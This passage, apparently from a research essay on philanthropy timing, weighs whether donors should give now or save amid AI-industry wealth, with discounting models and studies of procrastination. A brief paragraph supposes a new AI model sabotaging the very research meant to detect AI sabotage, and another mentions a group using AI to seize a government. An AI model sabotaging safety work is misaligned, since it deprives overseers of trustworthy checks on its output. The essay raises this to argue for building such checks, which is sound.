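Measuring impact by share of funding is also an assumption, which makes sense if a field has so few good projects that each extra dollar does less good as total funding grows. If AI labour let the field use every dollar equally well, $10 billion would do ten times as much good as $1 billion, however much anyone else gave. The argument for saving therefore depends heavily on MacAskill's claim about labour. If that claim is wrong, high investment returns mostly give the donor a larger share of the funding in a more crowded field.

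One reader of the reply also doubted the returns, arguing that anyone who could earn them so predictably should start a trading firm. Manifund answered that obvious investments such as Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had done far better than the market in recent years. The reader owned as much of this kind of investment as possible but objected to treating future gains as known, and that objection seems right.

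### Can the money wait for AI staff?

MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually have her foundation run by "some aligned AI", meaning one that reliably pursues the aims its users intend. Manifund says that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend the money while people still have some power, and use more AI as it improves.

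The objection is strongest for alignment itself. A donor can safely give alignment to an AI only if she already has good reason to trust it, in which case somebody has already solved much of the problem. The objection is weaker for work such as computer security, where people can test much of what an AI produces without trusting it.

Manifund also argues that good giving takes practice. New organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and donors learn by looking back at earlier grants. MacAskill similarly thinks his whole argument might fail if expanding philanthropy requires a long sequence of real-world lessons that AI labour can't speed up.

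MacAskill and Manifund disagree less than you would expect from their figures of 5 per cent and 30 to 50 per cent. MacAskill separates ordinary giving from spending now that will help a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time, which he thinks will "often actually look the best". Manifund replies that ordinary giving has much the same effect, because it starts organisations that can grow later. If so, a donor who follows MacAskill's advice may fund many of the projects Manifund recommends.

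MacAskill and Manifund disagree about how many good projects exist. MacAskill sees opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund cites $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections, and probably much more in 2028. This shows that politics can absorb the money, but not what another billion would achieve. Manifund also suggests $100 million for its own grants programme, where it has a conflict of interest.

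### Giving before the new donors arrive

A smaller donor can make a version of the same argument without any view about an intelligence explosion. Many Anthropic employees care about AI safety and plan to donate. By late 2025, some donors had concluded they should give before those donations arrived, even if it meant drawing on their savings.

Suppose a charity will receive $2 million from other donors this year and $20 million next year. A gift of $200,000 would add 10 per cent to its budget this year, or 1 per cent next year. If each extra per cent does the same amount of good, the gift does ten times as much good this year. It may do even more if the charity uses it to train managers who can put next year's money to use.

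The new money may not come, but that alone doesn't overturn the argument. If there is a 50 per cent chance that other people give only $2 million again next year, waiting adds an expected

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%,

which is still well below 10 per cent.

The result changes if a disappointment would leave the charity worse off than before. Suppose its other funding would drop to $1 million, so $200,000 would add 20 per cent. Waiting then adds 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%, slightly more than giving now. Something like this happened in 2022, when people left jobs to start AI safety projects with money they expected from FTX. After FTX failed, more people were competing for the remaining money, and a donor with savings could do more good than usual.

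Saving FTX's own gifts would have been less reliable protection. In the comments on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post about the effects of sudden wealth on effective altruism, one reader suggested that following Trammell's advice might have preserved much of the money. Another replied that FTX's charitable fund had given away only about $150–200 million, and that creditors could reclaim much of it, especially if the recipients hadn't spent it.

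Some people go further and urge those who own shares in AI companies to sell now and donate most of what they intend to give. They expect much more money to become available soon, and they point out that organisations funded today can grow, much as investments do. Apart from giving, an employee whose job and savings depend on the same company can reduce her financial risk by selling some of her shares.

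The main reply to the case for spending now is that a donor may know of a better project next year. Suppose she thinks $1 given to her favourite project today does as much good as $1.60 given to it in a year. If she could fund only that project, she should wait only if she expects a return above 60 per cent. But because she may find a better project by then, she values $1.30 that she can spend on anything as much as $1.60 tied to the old project. She should therefore wait if she expects a return above 30 per cent. However, some of what she hopes to learn will come from projects that somebody funds this year.

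Taxes can justify a short wait. An American who gives shares directly to charity avoids the capital gains tax she would owe if she sold them first. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) also describes a scheme at Anthropic that matches staff donations by up to three to one. A tax saving of a third can't make up for a tenfold loss of impact from waiting, but a match that turns $1 into $4 can outweigh a smaller loss if earlier gifts wouldn't qualify. A donor-advised fund gives a tax deduction at once and lets the donor choose charities later, but it can't support most political campaigning, which some AI safety donors consider the best use of their money.

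### What the share listing changed

In December 2025, the median forecast on Manifold, a prediction market, was that Anthropic would list its shares in June 2027. It listed seven months earlier, on 19 November 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a new charitable fund (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

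Charities will have to wait for most of this money. Staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day (Dina 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders can also withdraw their pledge, which the company's filing describes as voluntary and revocable.

The pledge's value moves with the share price. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge at the latest private price. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At those prices, the pledge was worth about $150 billion at the open and $131 billion at the close. That fall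 of about $19 billion is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away this year.

Anthropic listed on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan also reported. OpenAI has put off its own listing, probably until 2027. Barmann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that the delay was "seeming wiser by the day", because the AI industry was going through one of its worst spells in recent memory.

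A bad autumn for AI shares exposes a problem with saving in them, though it doesn't show that MacAskill is wrong about long-run returns. If the shares rise sharply, other donors will be rich too, and an extra dollar may do little. If they crash, charities that depend on AI wealth will need help when the saver has least to give. Someone saving in case the expected donations from AI wealth don't arrive should hold other assets.

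The argument for giving before spring also depends on the field. Technical safety research will probably attract a good deal of money from Anthropic's staff. Campaigns to halt AI development probably won't, because their jobs and remaining shares give the staff a reason to oppose such campaigns. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* feared that charities and grantmakers would stay off the subject to avoid annoying new funders. A donor who supports these campaigns can't expect newcomers to replace her next year, so she loses less by waiting than a donor to technical research does, unless the political opportunity passes first.

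### How fast should the OpenAI Foundation spend?

The OpenAI Foundation faces the same choice with far more money. Berger attributes roughly half of the $400 billion to it. The foundation has promised to give away at least $1 billion in 2026, about 0.5 per cent of its share. It has also committed $25 billion over an unspecified period, which would take twenty-five years at $1 billion a year.

Critics argue that the foundation should spend much faster whatever happens to OpenAI. If the shares keep rising by, say, 30 per cent a year, it could give away 10 per cent of its assets annually and still grow by 17 per cent. If the shares collapse after it has waited, it will have missed the chance to use the money. And if OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, charitable money may matter much less afterwards.

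These arguments aren't equally good. Being able to afford a gift today doesn't prove that it would do more good than a larger one later. If the shares doubled every year, $1 billion would become $64 billion in six years, and many charities would be willing to wait. The danger of a collapse is a reason to sell the shares, but the foundation could keep the proceeds in government bonds. The last argument does favour spending soon, unless MacAskill is right that money will do most good during the transformation.

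The best defence of the OpenAI Foundation is that giving away billions well is hard. Coefficient Giving made grants for more than a decade before it directed over $1 billion in a single year. In September, Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that it was on track for $2 billion this year. Berger, its CEO, suspects that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become a private foundation, which would require it to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets each year. On $200 billion, that would be $10 billion a year, five times Coefficient Giving's projected total for this year.

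This is a sound reason for a modest first year, but it gets weaker each year if the foundation doesn't hire and train the people it needs. One proposal is for the foundation to publish a timetable for raising its spending to 5 per cent of assets by 2028. Outsiders could then tell whether it was preparing to spend or just accumulating money.

The timetable would need to count money only once it reaches people who will use it. Reich points out in Asterisk's discussion that the foundation could legally meet its $1 billion promise by putting the money into a donor-advised fund, where it might sit for years. Berger doubts the foundation would think it was allowed to do this.

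The foundation's directors may also have a motive for delay unrelated to doing good. Most of them sit on the company's board, and a large sale of shares could lower the price before OpenAI's own listing. Their caution may still be sincere, but this possible motive is a reason to ask them for dates.

### Which research can wait for AI researchers?

MacAskill's question about whether to spend money now or save it also applies to a researcher's time. If an AI system could do her project in a week in 2028, she might do better to spend 2027 on something else, though she still has to decide which project to leave for later.

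Let V be the value of finishing a project in time, and p the chance that AI researchers will finish it in time if she leaves it to them. The expected loss from leaving it is

(1 − p) × V.

Suppose one project is worth 10 units and has an 80 per cent chance of being finished by AI, so the expected loss from leaving it is 2 units. Another is worth 4 units but has only a 10 per cent chance, so the expected loss is 3.6 units. Someone with time for one project should do the second, even though the first is worth more.

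The value of p depends on the kind of work, so a single date at which "AI can do research" is a poor guide to it. Success on short tasks can also mislead a donor, for example if AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) complete half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

A research project takes much more than a few hours' work. If it had ten steps of that length, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, an agent working alone would complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The odds are better in practice, because a person can notice a failure and try again or do the step herself. But with agents like these, she would usually gain more by using AI on her project than by leaving it for AI to do. Agents are improving quickly, so she should check their abilities again within the year.

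The problems best left for future AI are those with a clear question and an easy way to check the answer. A computer can check a formal proof, and another team can rerun an experiment. Population ethics, which MacAskill would like AI to speed up, needs no laboratory, but it is harder to leave because nobody has a test that shows whether a moral argument is right.

Research on whether AI systems can be trusted to do research can't wait for those systems to do it. Suppose a company asks a new model to work out how to detect sabotage by AI models. If the model sabotages the work, its answer will be useless or harmful. People need a way to check its work first, even if they develop it with help from older and weaker systems.

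Other dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges of very fast progress, and argues that people can't always leave such challenges to future AI systems. If a small group used AI to seize a government, the group would also control much of the AI labour that might have prevented the seizure. A legislature could also take two years to pass rules against such a seizure, even if an AI system drafted them in an afternoon.

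AI labour may also cost more than many safety researchers can pay. If a charity's ten researchers each used $2,000 of AI a day for 250 days a year, the charity would need $5 million a year on top of salaries. A group that plans to leave its hardest problems to AI therefore has a reason to save some money, as MacAskill recommends. While it waits, it can also write down exactly what the AI should solve and build tests for the AI's answers.

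## Can every single delay be reasonable and the whole still be a mistake?

A charity that is saving its money to spend on AI that can do research has to decide at some point that the AI is good enough to start. If AI gets better and cheaper every year, next year will always look like a better time to start than this one. The charity could be right about that every year and still never fund any research.

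Suppose a dollar does 6 per cent more good for each year that a donor waits, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that she loses the fund. Waiting one more year multiplies the good she can expect to do by

1.06 × 0.98 ≈ 1.039.

Her situation is the same every January, so if she waits whenever next year looks better than this year, she will never give anything.

| When she spends the fund | Chance that she still has it | Good done if she does | Expected good |
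|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| In 10 years | 82% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| In 50 years | 36% | 18 | 6.7 |
| In 100 years | 13% | 339 | 45 |
| Never | – | – | 0 |

The expected good grows without limit the later the donor spends, but it is zero if she never spends. No date is best, because waiting one more year is always better. Dickens's early rule, to wait another year if the interest rate exceeds the yearly chance of extinction, has the same problem. It compares two dates correctly, but a donor who applies it again every year may never spend.

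The philosopher John Pollock described this problem with a bottle of wine that improves every day forever. An immortal owner always does better to open it tomorrow than today, and so never drinks it. The version about charitable giving is called the philanthropist's paradox. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a version with an AI agent that has a growing reservoir it can tap only once. If the agent believes its future is infinite, it never taps the reservoir.

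Real donors have a last possible date for spending, which removes the paradox because there is then a best plan. But on these numbers the best plan is to wait until that date, which is very strange advice. If the fund could run for 200 years, waiting until the end would do about 2,000 times as much expected good as spending now, with less than a 2 per cent chance that any of the fund was left to spend.

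Setting a date doesn't help if the donor will postpone it when it arrives. Suppose she cares only about people who are alive when she makes the decision. In 2026 she plans to give in 2056, when most of them will still be living and her money should do about three times as much good. But by 2056 she also cares about everyone born since, so she decides to wait until 2086 for the same reason. She could have foreseen at the start that after a few more delays, nobody she cared about in 2026 would be alive to benefit.

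### When diminishing returns settle the matter

So far we have assumed that twice the money does twice the good. In most fields it does less, because funders pay for the best projects first. A donor who saves for a century and then spends everything in one year will fund some poor projects, after passing over excellent ones in every earlier year. She would do more good by spreading her spending out.

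The standard model of this goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, and both Trammell and Dickens have used versions of it to advise philanthropists. It needs three numbers:

- r is the yearly return on the fund after inflation.
- δ (delta) is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the good she can expect from later spending shrinks. If she values people equally whenever they live, this is roughly the hazard rate.
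- η (eta) measures how strongly returns diminish. If yearly spending is c, one more dollar does good in proportion to 1/c^η. With η = 0, returns don't diminish at all. With η = 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good.

On the best plan, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar that she holds back for a year grows by r, loses δ in expected value, and then does less good if spending has risen in the meantime. These effects balance when spending grows by (r − δ)/η a year. A fund can support spending that grows at that rate for ever if she spends the rest of the return, r − (r − δ)/η, which simplifies to

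yearly spending share = (δ + (η − 1)r)/η.

With η = 1 and δ = 2 per cent, she should spend 2 per cent of the fund each year, whatever the return. A higher return makes saving more attractive, but it also makes her richer, and the two effects cancel out. If the odds of powerful AI by 2038 are even, the hazard is 5.6 per cent a year, and she should spend about that share of the fund each year. If the odds are even by 2028, she should spend about 29 per cent a year.

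Now suppose returns diminish more slowly, so that η = 0.5, with r = 5 per cent and δ = 2 per cent. The formula gives

(0.02 − 0.5 × 0.05)/0.5 = −1 per cent.

Nobody can spend a negative share of a fund, so the result means that no best plan exists. A funder who cuts her spending from 5 per cent a year to 2 per cent multiplies the expected total over all future years by about 2.5. Cutting it from 5 per cent to 1.1 per cent multiplies the total by about 19, and cutting it from 5 per cent to 1.01 per cent multiplies it by about 180. At 1 per cent or any lower rate above zero, the total is infinite, but if she never spends anything, it is zero. Diminishing returns remove the problem only if they are strong enough for the discount rate to exceed (1 − η) × r, which is 2.5 per cent here.

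I would take the infinite total as a sign that the assumptions have failed, since no fund can earn 5 per cent for ever at a constant risk. <br>

The formula also assumes that one funder pays for the whole field. Someone who gives $5,000 to a field that spends $500 million a year doesn't noticeably use up its good projects, so her own gift faces almost no diminishing returns. Her decision depends on how fast everyone else's spending grows. With η = 1, a 5 per cent return and a 2 per cent discount rate, she should give now if the field's spending is growing by more than about 3 per cent a year, and wait if it is growing more slowly. Under this rule, a change in other donors' behaviour can be a reason for her to stop waiting.

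### The man who turned the dial

Delay can be endless even without a fund that grows for ever. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (2012, first published in 1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that runs electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating), and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out all the settings, and then he must either stay where he was or move up by one for $10,000. He can never permanently return to a lower setting.

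Every week, $10,000 seems well worth a change that he can't feel. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million, is in agony, and would rather be back at setting 0 without the money. His preferences form a loop, because he prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves someone's concerns badly although each choice seems to serve them well.

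Quinn thought most of us were like this man in some way. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Futility Closet, 2013) quotes his comparison with the link "between pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives". Chrisoula Andreou's *Understanding procrastination* (2007) develops that comparison, arguing that genuine procrastination exists and that preference loops support it.

Andreou also applied the puzzle to pollution, in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Andreou shows that a single person, or a perfectly united group, could ruin their own surroundings through a long series of acts that each do negligible harm. This could happen without the conflict commonly used to explain environmental damage, in which each polluter gains while other people bear most of the harm. If that is right, a government with no rivals and no internal quarrels could still put off a safety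 rule a month at a time until it was too late.

Corvino (2021), in *Climate Change, Individual Preferences, and Procrastination*, gives the example of a man with high cholesterol who loves cheese. One more slice would please him and make no difference to his health, and the same is true of the slice after that. He would eat himself into serious illness without his preferences ever changing, so the cause isn't a failure of resolve at the crucial moment.

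Luke Elson argues in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) that governments face the same temptation with whole policies. A small rise in British taxes on flights might close a regional airport and put people out of work, but would make almost no difference to the climate. Elson, like Quinn, advises considering the whole sequence, picking a reasonable place to stop, and stopping there. The exact place is somewhat arbitrary. For example, Elson would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in the arm, but thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable.

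### Is each step really harmless?

Defenders of ordinary decision theory deny that every turn of the dial is reasonable. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out their argument that extra money is worth less to a man the more he already has, while each step adds to his pain, whether or not he can feel the difference. As an invented example, suppose the first payment is worth 100 units to him, the second 50, the third 33 and so on, and each step adds 2 units of pain. He should stop at the fiftieth payment, which is worth 2 units, because every later payment is worth less than the pain it brings, which makes each further turn a small mistake.

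This reply is even stronger for existential risk than for the dial. Suppose a foundation keeps putting off a pandemic programme, and each month of delay carries a 0.2 per cent chance of a pandemic that the programme would have stopped. Nobody will notice a risk of that size, but over ten years the chance of at least one such pandemic is about 21 per cent. Each month's added risk is tiny but definite, so the foundation can weigh it against what it gains from the delay. If it gains only a quieter month in the office, even the first month of delay was a mistake. I suspect many delays that seem reasonable one by one are mistakes of this kind, in which somebody has treated a small risk as zero.

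But this reply doesn't solve the puzzle. Budolfson describes a variation in which a technician sets the dial at the best point and makes the man a one-time offer of $10,000 to go one setting higher. The man knows that accepting would leave him slightly worse off overall, but it still seems reasonable to take the money, since he would be $10,000 richer and couldn't feel the extra current.

Andreou accepts that the man can rationally prefer the next setting at every point on the dial. In *Choosing Well* (2023), the book Budolfson is discussing, Andreou adds that people also sort outcomes into broad categories, such as terrible and fantastic, and that it is irrational to end up in a low category if a higher one was available. The man must therefore stop somewhere in the best category, even though he would always rather go one step further.

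In *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), Duncan MacIntosh argues instead that having looping preferences and acting on them isn't irrational, so the delays aren't imprudent. That might excuse someone who harms only himself, but not a donor who aims to reduce a risk. Whatever the donor preferred each year, a fund that never gives has done less for that aim than one that gave everything on the first day.

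Budolfson doubts that any of these theories would help someone actually wearing the device. Nobody could tell in advance which setting was best, because nobody has lived with that much pain or money. The practical advice is to keep going until you can tell you have passed the best point, and then stop. Budolfson compares this to a game with a secret number between 1 and 1,000. A player who stays in wins $10,000 a day until the day that matches the number, and then loses $100. She should obviously keep playing until her first loss.

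That works because finding out costs only $100. If the first loss took all her winnings, a player who followed the advice would always finish with nothing. In that game, she should decide beforehand to stop after 500 days, which gives her an even chance of winning $5 million. Waiting to act on an existential risk is much more like this second game, because the clearest sign of having waited too long may be the catastrophe itself.

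### Failing with no wrong day

Each delay to the pandemic programme is easy to criticise because the programme has a definite monthly risk. Some important projects have no such figure. Tenenbaum holds that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is, and gives the example of writing a decent novel. The writer has no date by which she must start and no set number of days she must spend on it. On nearly every day, she would prefer to do something else and could do so without endangering the book. But if she always does, she will never finish, and she would rather write every day than let that happen.

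She wants a reasonable mixture of writing and the rest of life. Many mixtures would be fine, many would clearly be bad, and reasonable people would disagree about some in between. According to Tenenbaum, she procrastinates by drifting from the acceptable mixtures through the doubtful ones to the unacceptable ones, without crossing a clear boundary. Her only failure is not having written the novel, because nobody could point to a particular Sunday when she should have put down the newspaper.

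Tenenbaum and Raffman also apply this idea to the self-torturer. They base their solution on what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion.

On Tenenbaum's account, people can procrastinate without being lazy or weak-willed. A writer may enjoy writing more than housework and still keep doing one more chore first, to get it out of the way. Someone with great self-control can do the same. A foundation that never wastes a dollar may therefore be as prone to procrastination as a careless one, particularly if it always has one more consultant's report to read before making its first grant.

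Replacing a vague aim with a slightly less vague one doesn't help much either. If the novelist decides to write from nine to seven with occasional exceptions, each exception is compatible with her policy, so she can still fail in the same way. A foundation that commits to making grants "in most years" has the same problem.

Tenenbaum judges the novelist by the result. If she finishes a decent novel, and not by luck, her idle first weeks were not irrational. This test needs changing for existential risk, because a foundation has no comparable result to examine. It is fairer to ask whether the foundation's pattern of choices gave it a good chance of acting in time.

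### The agent that trusts its successor

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how an AI system could reason about itself and its future versions. Researchers in this field have found a form of endless delay that involves no temptation. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call it the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by analogy with a person who always plans to do a task later.

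Their agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. It reasons like this:

1. If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have a proof that it will be pressed later.
2. My proofs are reliable, so in both cases the button will be pressed.
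3. I therefore don't need to press it now.

The reasoning is the same at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

The mistake lies in the second line, where the agent assumes that whatever its later self proves is true. Let T be the agent's system of axioms and φ any statement. The assumption is that T proves

if T proves φ, then φ.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that if a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some statement φ, it can also prove φ. Let φ be the statement that someone eventually presses the button. The agent can then prove that this will happen just because it trusts its own proofs, even though it is never going to press the button. If it trusts its proofs of every statement in this way, it can prove anything, including that 0 = 1.

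Fallenstein and Soares could avoid the paradox by giving the agent only the ordinary axioms of mathematics. The agent can't prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve obviously safe changes to its own program, which they call the Löbian obstacle. One partial solution is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms than the version before it, so that an agent at level seven can trust one at level six. An agent that starts at level seven can then rewrite itself only seven times before it runs out of levels.

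According to *Vingean Reflection*, a report on a workshop about these problems, at least two later designs avoid both the procrastination paradox and Löb's obstacle, though the researchers were still dissatisfied with them. A commenter on the report suggested that in a good solution, some particular version of the agent must have checked each decision itself instead of leaving the checking to another version. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that escape Löb's obstacle by weighing probabilities. But weighing probabilities isn't enough by itself, since Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

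None of this is evidence about how often people procrastinate, or why. The agent has an endless future, complete confidence in its later self and no preference about timing. It would do best to press the button at once if pressing it did even 1 per cent less good at each later step, or if the agent had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down before the next step. Donors worried about existential risk face losses like these all the time, which gives them a reason to act that the agent lacks.

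But people can make the agent's circular argument. Suppose a foundation's board leaves its money unspent in 2026 because it trusts the 2027 board to spend it well. The 2027 board has the same members and rules, and it trusts the 2028 board in the same way. "We will do it later" is a good reason to wait only if something will be different later, such as a finished trial or a law that is due for revision. A future board's good sense alone is no reason to expect it to act, because the present board is just as sensible and isn't acting.

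### Comparing whole plans

The donor with the growing fund, the man with the dial, the novelist and the agent with the button all ask whether one more delay is acceptable, but not how the delays will end. A donor can avoid this mistake by comparing complete plans, such as giving everything this year, spending 5 per cent a year, or saving until a particular law comes up for revision and then giving everything. She can still change her plan when she learns something new, but she should then compare the new plan, including how it ends, with giving now.

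This can reverse the answer. With 6 per cent growth and a 2 per cent hazard, saving for ten years and then giving does 1.46 times as much expected good as giving today. That figure assumes that she will certainly give in the tenth year if she still has the money. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that she will, and the money otherwise does no good, the plan is worth

0.6 × 1.46 ≈ 0.88,

and she should give today. She needs to be at least 68 per cent sure that she will stop waiting when the time comes. The yearly comparison leaves this probability out, so it can recommend ten delays in a row to someone who should never have started.

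## How often does "later" become "never", and why?

Waiting ten years makes sense for the donor with the growing fund only if she is at least 68 per cent sure that she will then give. If her chance of dropping the plan is the same every year, it has to be below about 3.7 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, she has only a 60 per cent chance of ever giving, so she should give today.

There is no good estimate of how often people who put off work on existential risk never do it. The research is mostly on students, and it is better at explaining why people delay than at predicting how often donors will. *Read This Paper Later* (Fischer, 1999) cites a survey in which 46 per cent of students said they always or nearly always procrastinated on term papers. The most common reasons were having too many other things to do (61 per cent) and disliking the task (at least 47 per cent). But unlike students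 with a term paper, donors have no deadline and can put off a gift for as long as they live.

### Small costs that feel large today

For more than eight months, the economist George Akerlof put off sending a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz. According to The New Yorker, he decided every morning to send it the next morning. He finally added the clothes to another friend's shipment shortly before going home himself.

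Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991) turned this experience into a model of repeated decisions in which each delay does little harm but the total can be large. The trouble of acting today seems greater than the same trouble tomorrow because it is more vivid. As an invented example, suppose a donor must do a day of dull paperwork before making a grant. She would normally rate the trouble at 100 units, but on the day itself it feels like 110. Each day of delay loses 6 units of good. Every morning, waiting seems to save her 10 units and lose only 6, so she waits. After 250 days she still hasn't done the paperwork, and she has lost 1,500 units of good to avoid 100 units of trouble.

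The vividness of today's effort can't by itself explain an endless delay. As Fischer points out, the donor must also be wrong about the future. If she realised that tomorrow would feel the same as today, she would see that she was choosing between today and never, and would do the paperwork. In a later lecture, Akerlof calls this mistake "naive procrastination".

People can also leave work to the last minute without making this mistake. In Fischer's model, a student has a fixed amount of free time before a deadline and would rather enjoy it sooner, so she plans from the start to work harder as the deadline approaches. But the model produces serious procrastination only if she is extremely impatient, and it can't explain why people put things off and wish they didn't.

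Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested a savings plan at a manufacturing firm, and the results fit the idea that sacrifices look easier in the future. Employees chose to save a modest part of their current pay but committed large parts of their future raises, and the average saving rate soon rose from 4.4 to 8.7 per cent. Akerlof notes that the aversion to losses could also explain this, because people don't feel a raise they never receive as a loss. So the result supports the model but doesn't show that vivid costs were responsible.

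An experiment on rats provides cleaner evidence, though it is further from philanthropy. *Procrastination* (Ainslie, 2010) describes how rats could avoid a five-second shock by accepting a half-second shock slightly earlier. When the short shock was 20 to 60 seconds away, they accepted it at least half the time, and in some conditions 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but they rarely accepted it when it would come immediately.

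### Why a better option can make things worse

A donor usually has to choose what to fund as well as when. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, show that the first choice can ruin the second. In their model, a person's valuation of the present and future is

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

where u₀ is how well off she is now and u₁, u₂ and so on are how well off she will be in later periods. The ordinary discount factor is δ. If β is below 1, she also gives the present extra weight over everything later, which is called present bias.

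Her forecast of her own β matters as much as β itself. A *sophisticated* person knows she will be just as biased next week. A *naive* person thinks the bias will be gone by then. A *partly naive* person expects some bias but underestimates it.

Suppose a naive donor has β = 0.9, and ordinary discounting over a few weeks is small enough to ignore. She can make a standard gift to an existing charity or design her own programme, which takes far more effort but does twice as much good. Either would do good for years.

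| | Standard gift | Her own programme |
|---|---|---|
| Effort needed | 9 units | 90 units |
| Good done each week once it starts | 2 units | 4 units |
| What a week's delay seems to save (10% of the effort) | 0.9 | 9 |
| What a week's delay seems to cost (90% of a week's good) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Her decision | Give today | Start next week |

If the standard gift were her only option, she would make it today. With both available, she plans to run the programme because it does more good. But every week she decides to start it the next week, so adding the better option leads her to do neither.

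A sophisticated donor with the same bias would start within three weeks. She would accept a delay of two weeks, which seems to cost 7.2 units and save 9, but not three weeks, which would cost 10.8. She knows that she won't be more disciplined later, so she can't keep telling herself that she will start next week.

Partial self-knowledge may not help at all. Suppose the donor believes that her β will be 0.95 from next week, so she foresees half of her bias. She expects that by then she will tolerate only one more week of delay, so she concludes that if she skips this week, she will start within two weeks. That delay is acceptable to her, so she skips. Each week she reasons the same way, so she never starts.

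O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a more general version of this. For any set of options that includes something worth doing, a person who is close enough to full self-knowledge will eventually act. But however small the gap in her self-knowledge, some set of options would make her delay forever.

They also find that people may procrastinate more over important goals than unimportant ones. A more important goal can justify a more ambitious plan, which is more tempting to put off because it takes more effort. This happens only when people are present-biased, somewhat naive about that bias, and able to choose between tasks. If any of these conditions is missing, higher stakes make action more likely, and sometimes they do even when all three are present. The third condition is easy to meet in existential risk work, because a donor can nearly always think of a more ambitious project than the one she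 could fund today.

None of this shows how often donors behave this way. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe endless delay as a product of their simple model, since real people face deadlines and may learn that their plans keep failing. They suspect that such learning is slow and doesn't carry over well from one task to another. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) lists field and laboratory studies in which people were at least partly naive, so the assumption of naivety is realistic, but the size of its effect on giving is unknown.

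### Plans that overrun

A person can be late without avoiding the work, because she underestimated how long it would take. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that a current project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late.

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The course coordinator then recorded the actual dates.

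| Forecast the students gave | Average forecast | Finished by their forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure understates the delay because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished when the records stopped two semesters later. Their forecasts were too optimistic, but students who predicted a later date did tend to finish later.

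If a foundation planned to wait two years before making its first grants and overran by the same proportion as the students' best estimates, it would wait about three years and three months. With even odds of powerful AI by 2038, the extra fifteen months would reduce the chance of acting in time by about 7 per cent. With even odds by 2028, they would reduce it by about 35 per cent. Thesis students are a poor guide to the exact overrun, but the bias isn't confined to them. *Backward planning* cites studies that found it in personal, academic and work tasks. A board of trustees may not help either, because Buehler and other colleagues later found that groups were even more optimistic than individuals, as Jarrett (2005) reports in *Is your time always running out?*

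In the 1994 research, people who thought aloud while making forecasts mostly described how the work would go and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken before. They tended to blame earlier delays on temporary outside events specific to that occasion. The optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with their forecast. People who forecast how long someone else would take overestimated the time instead.

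### Finding a good enough excuse

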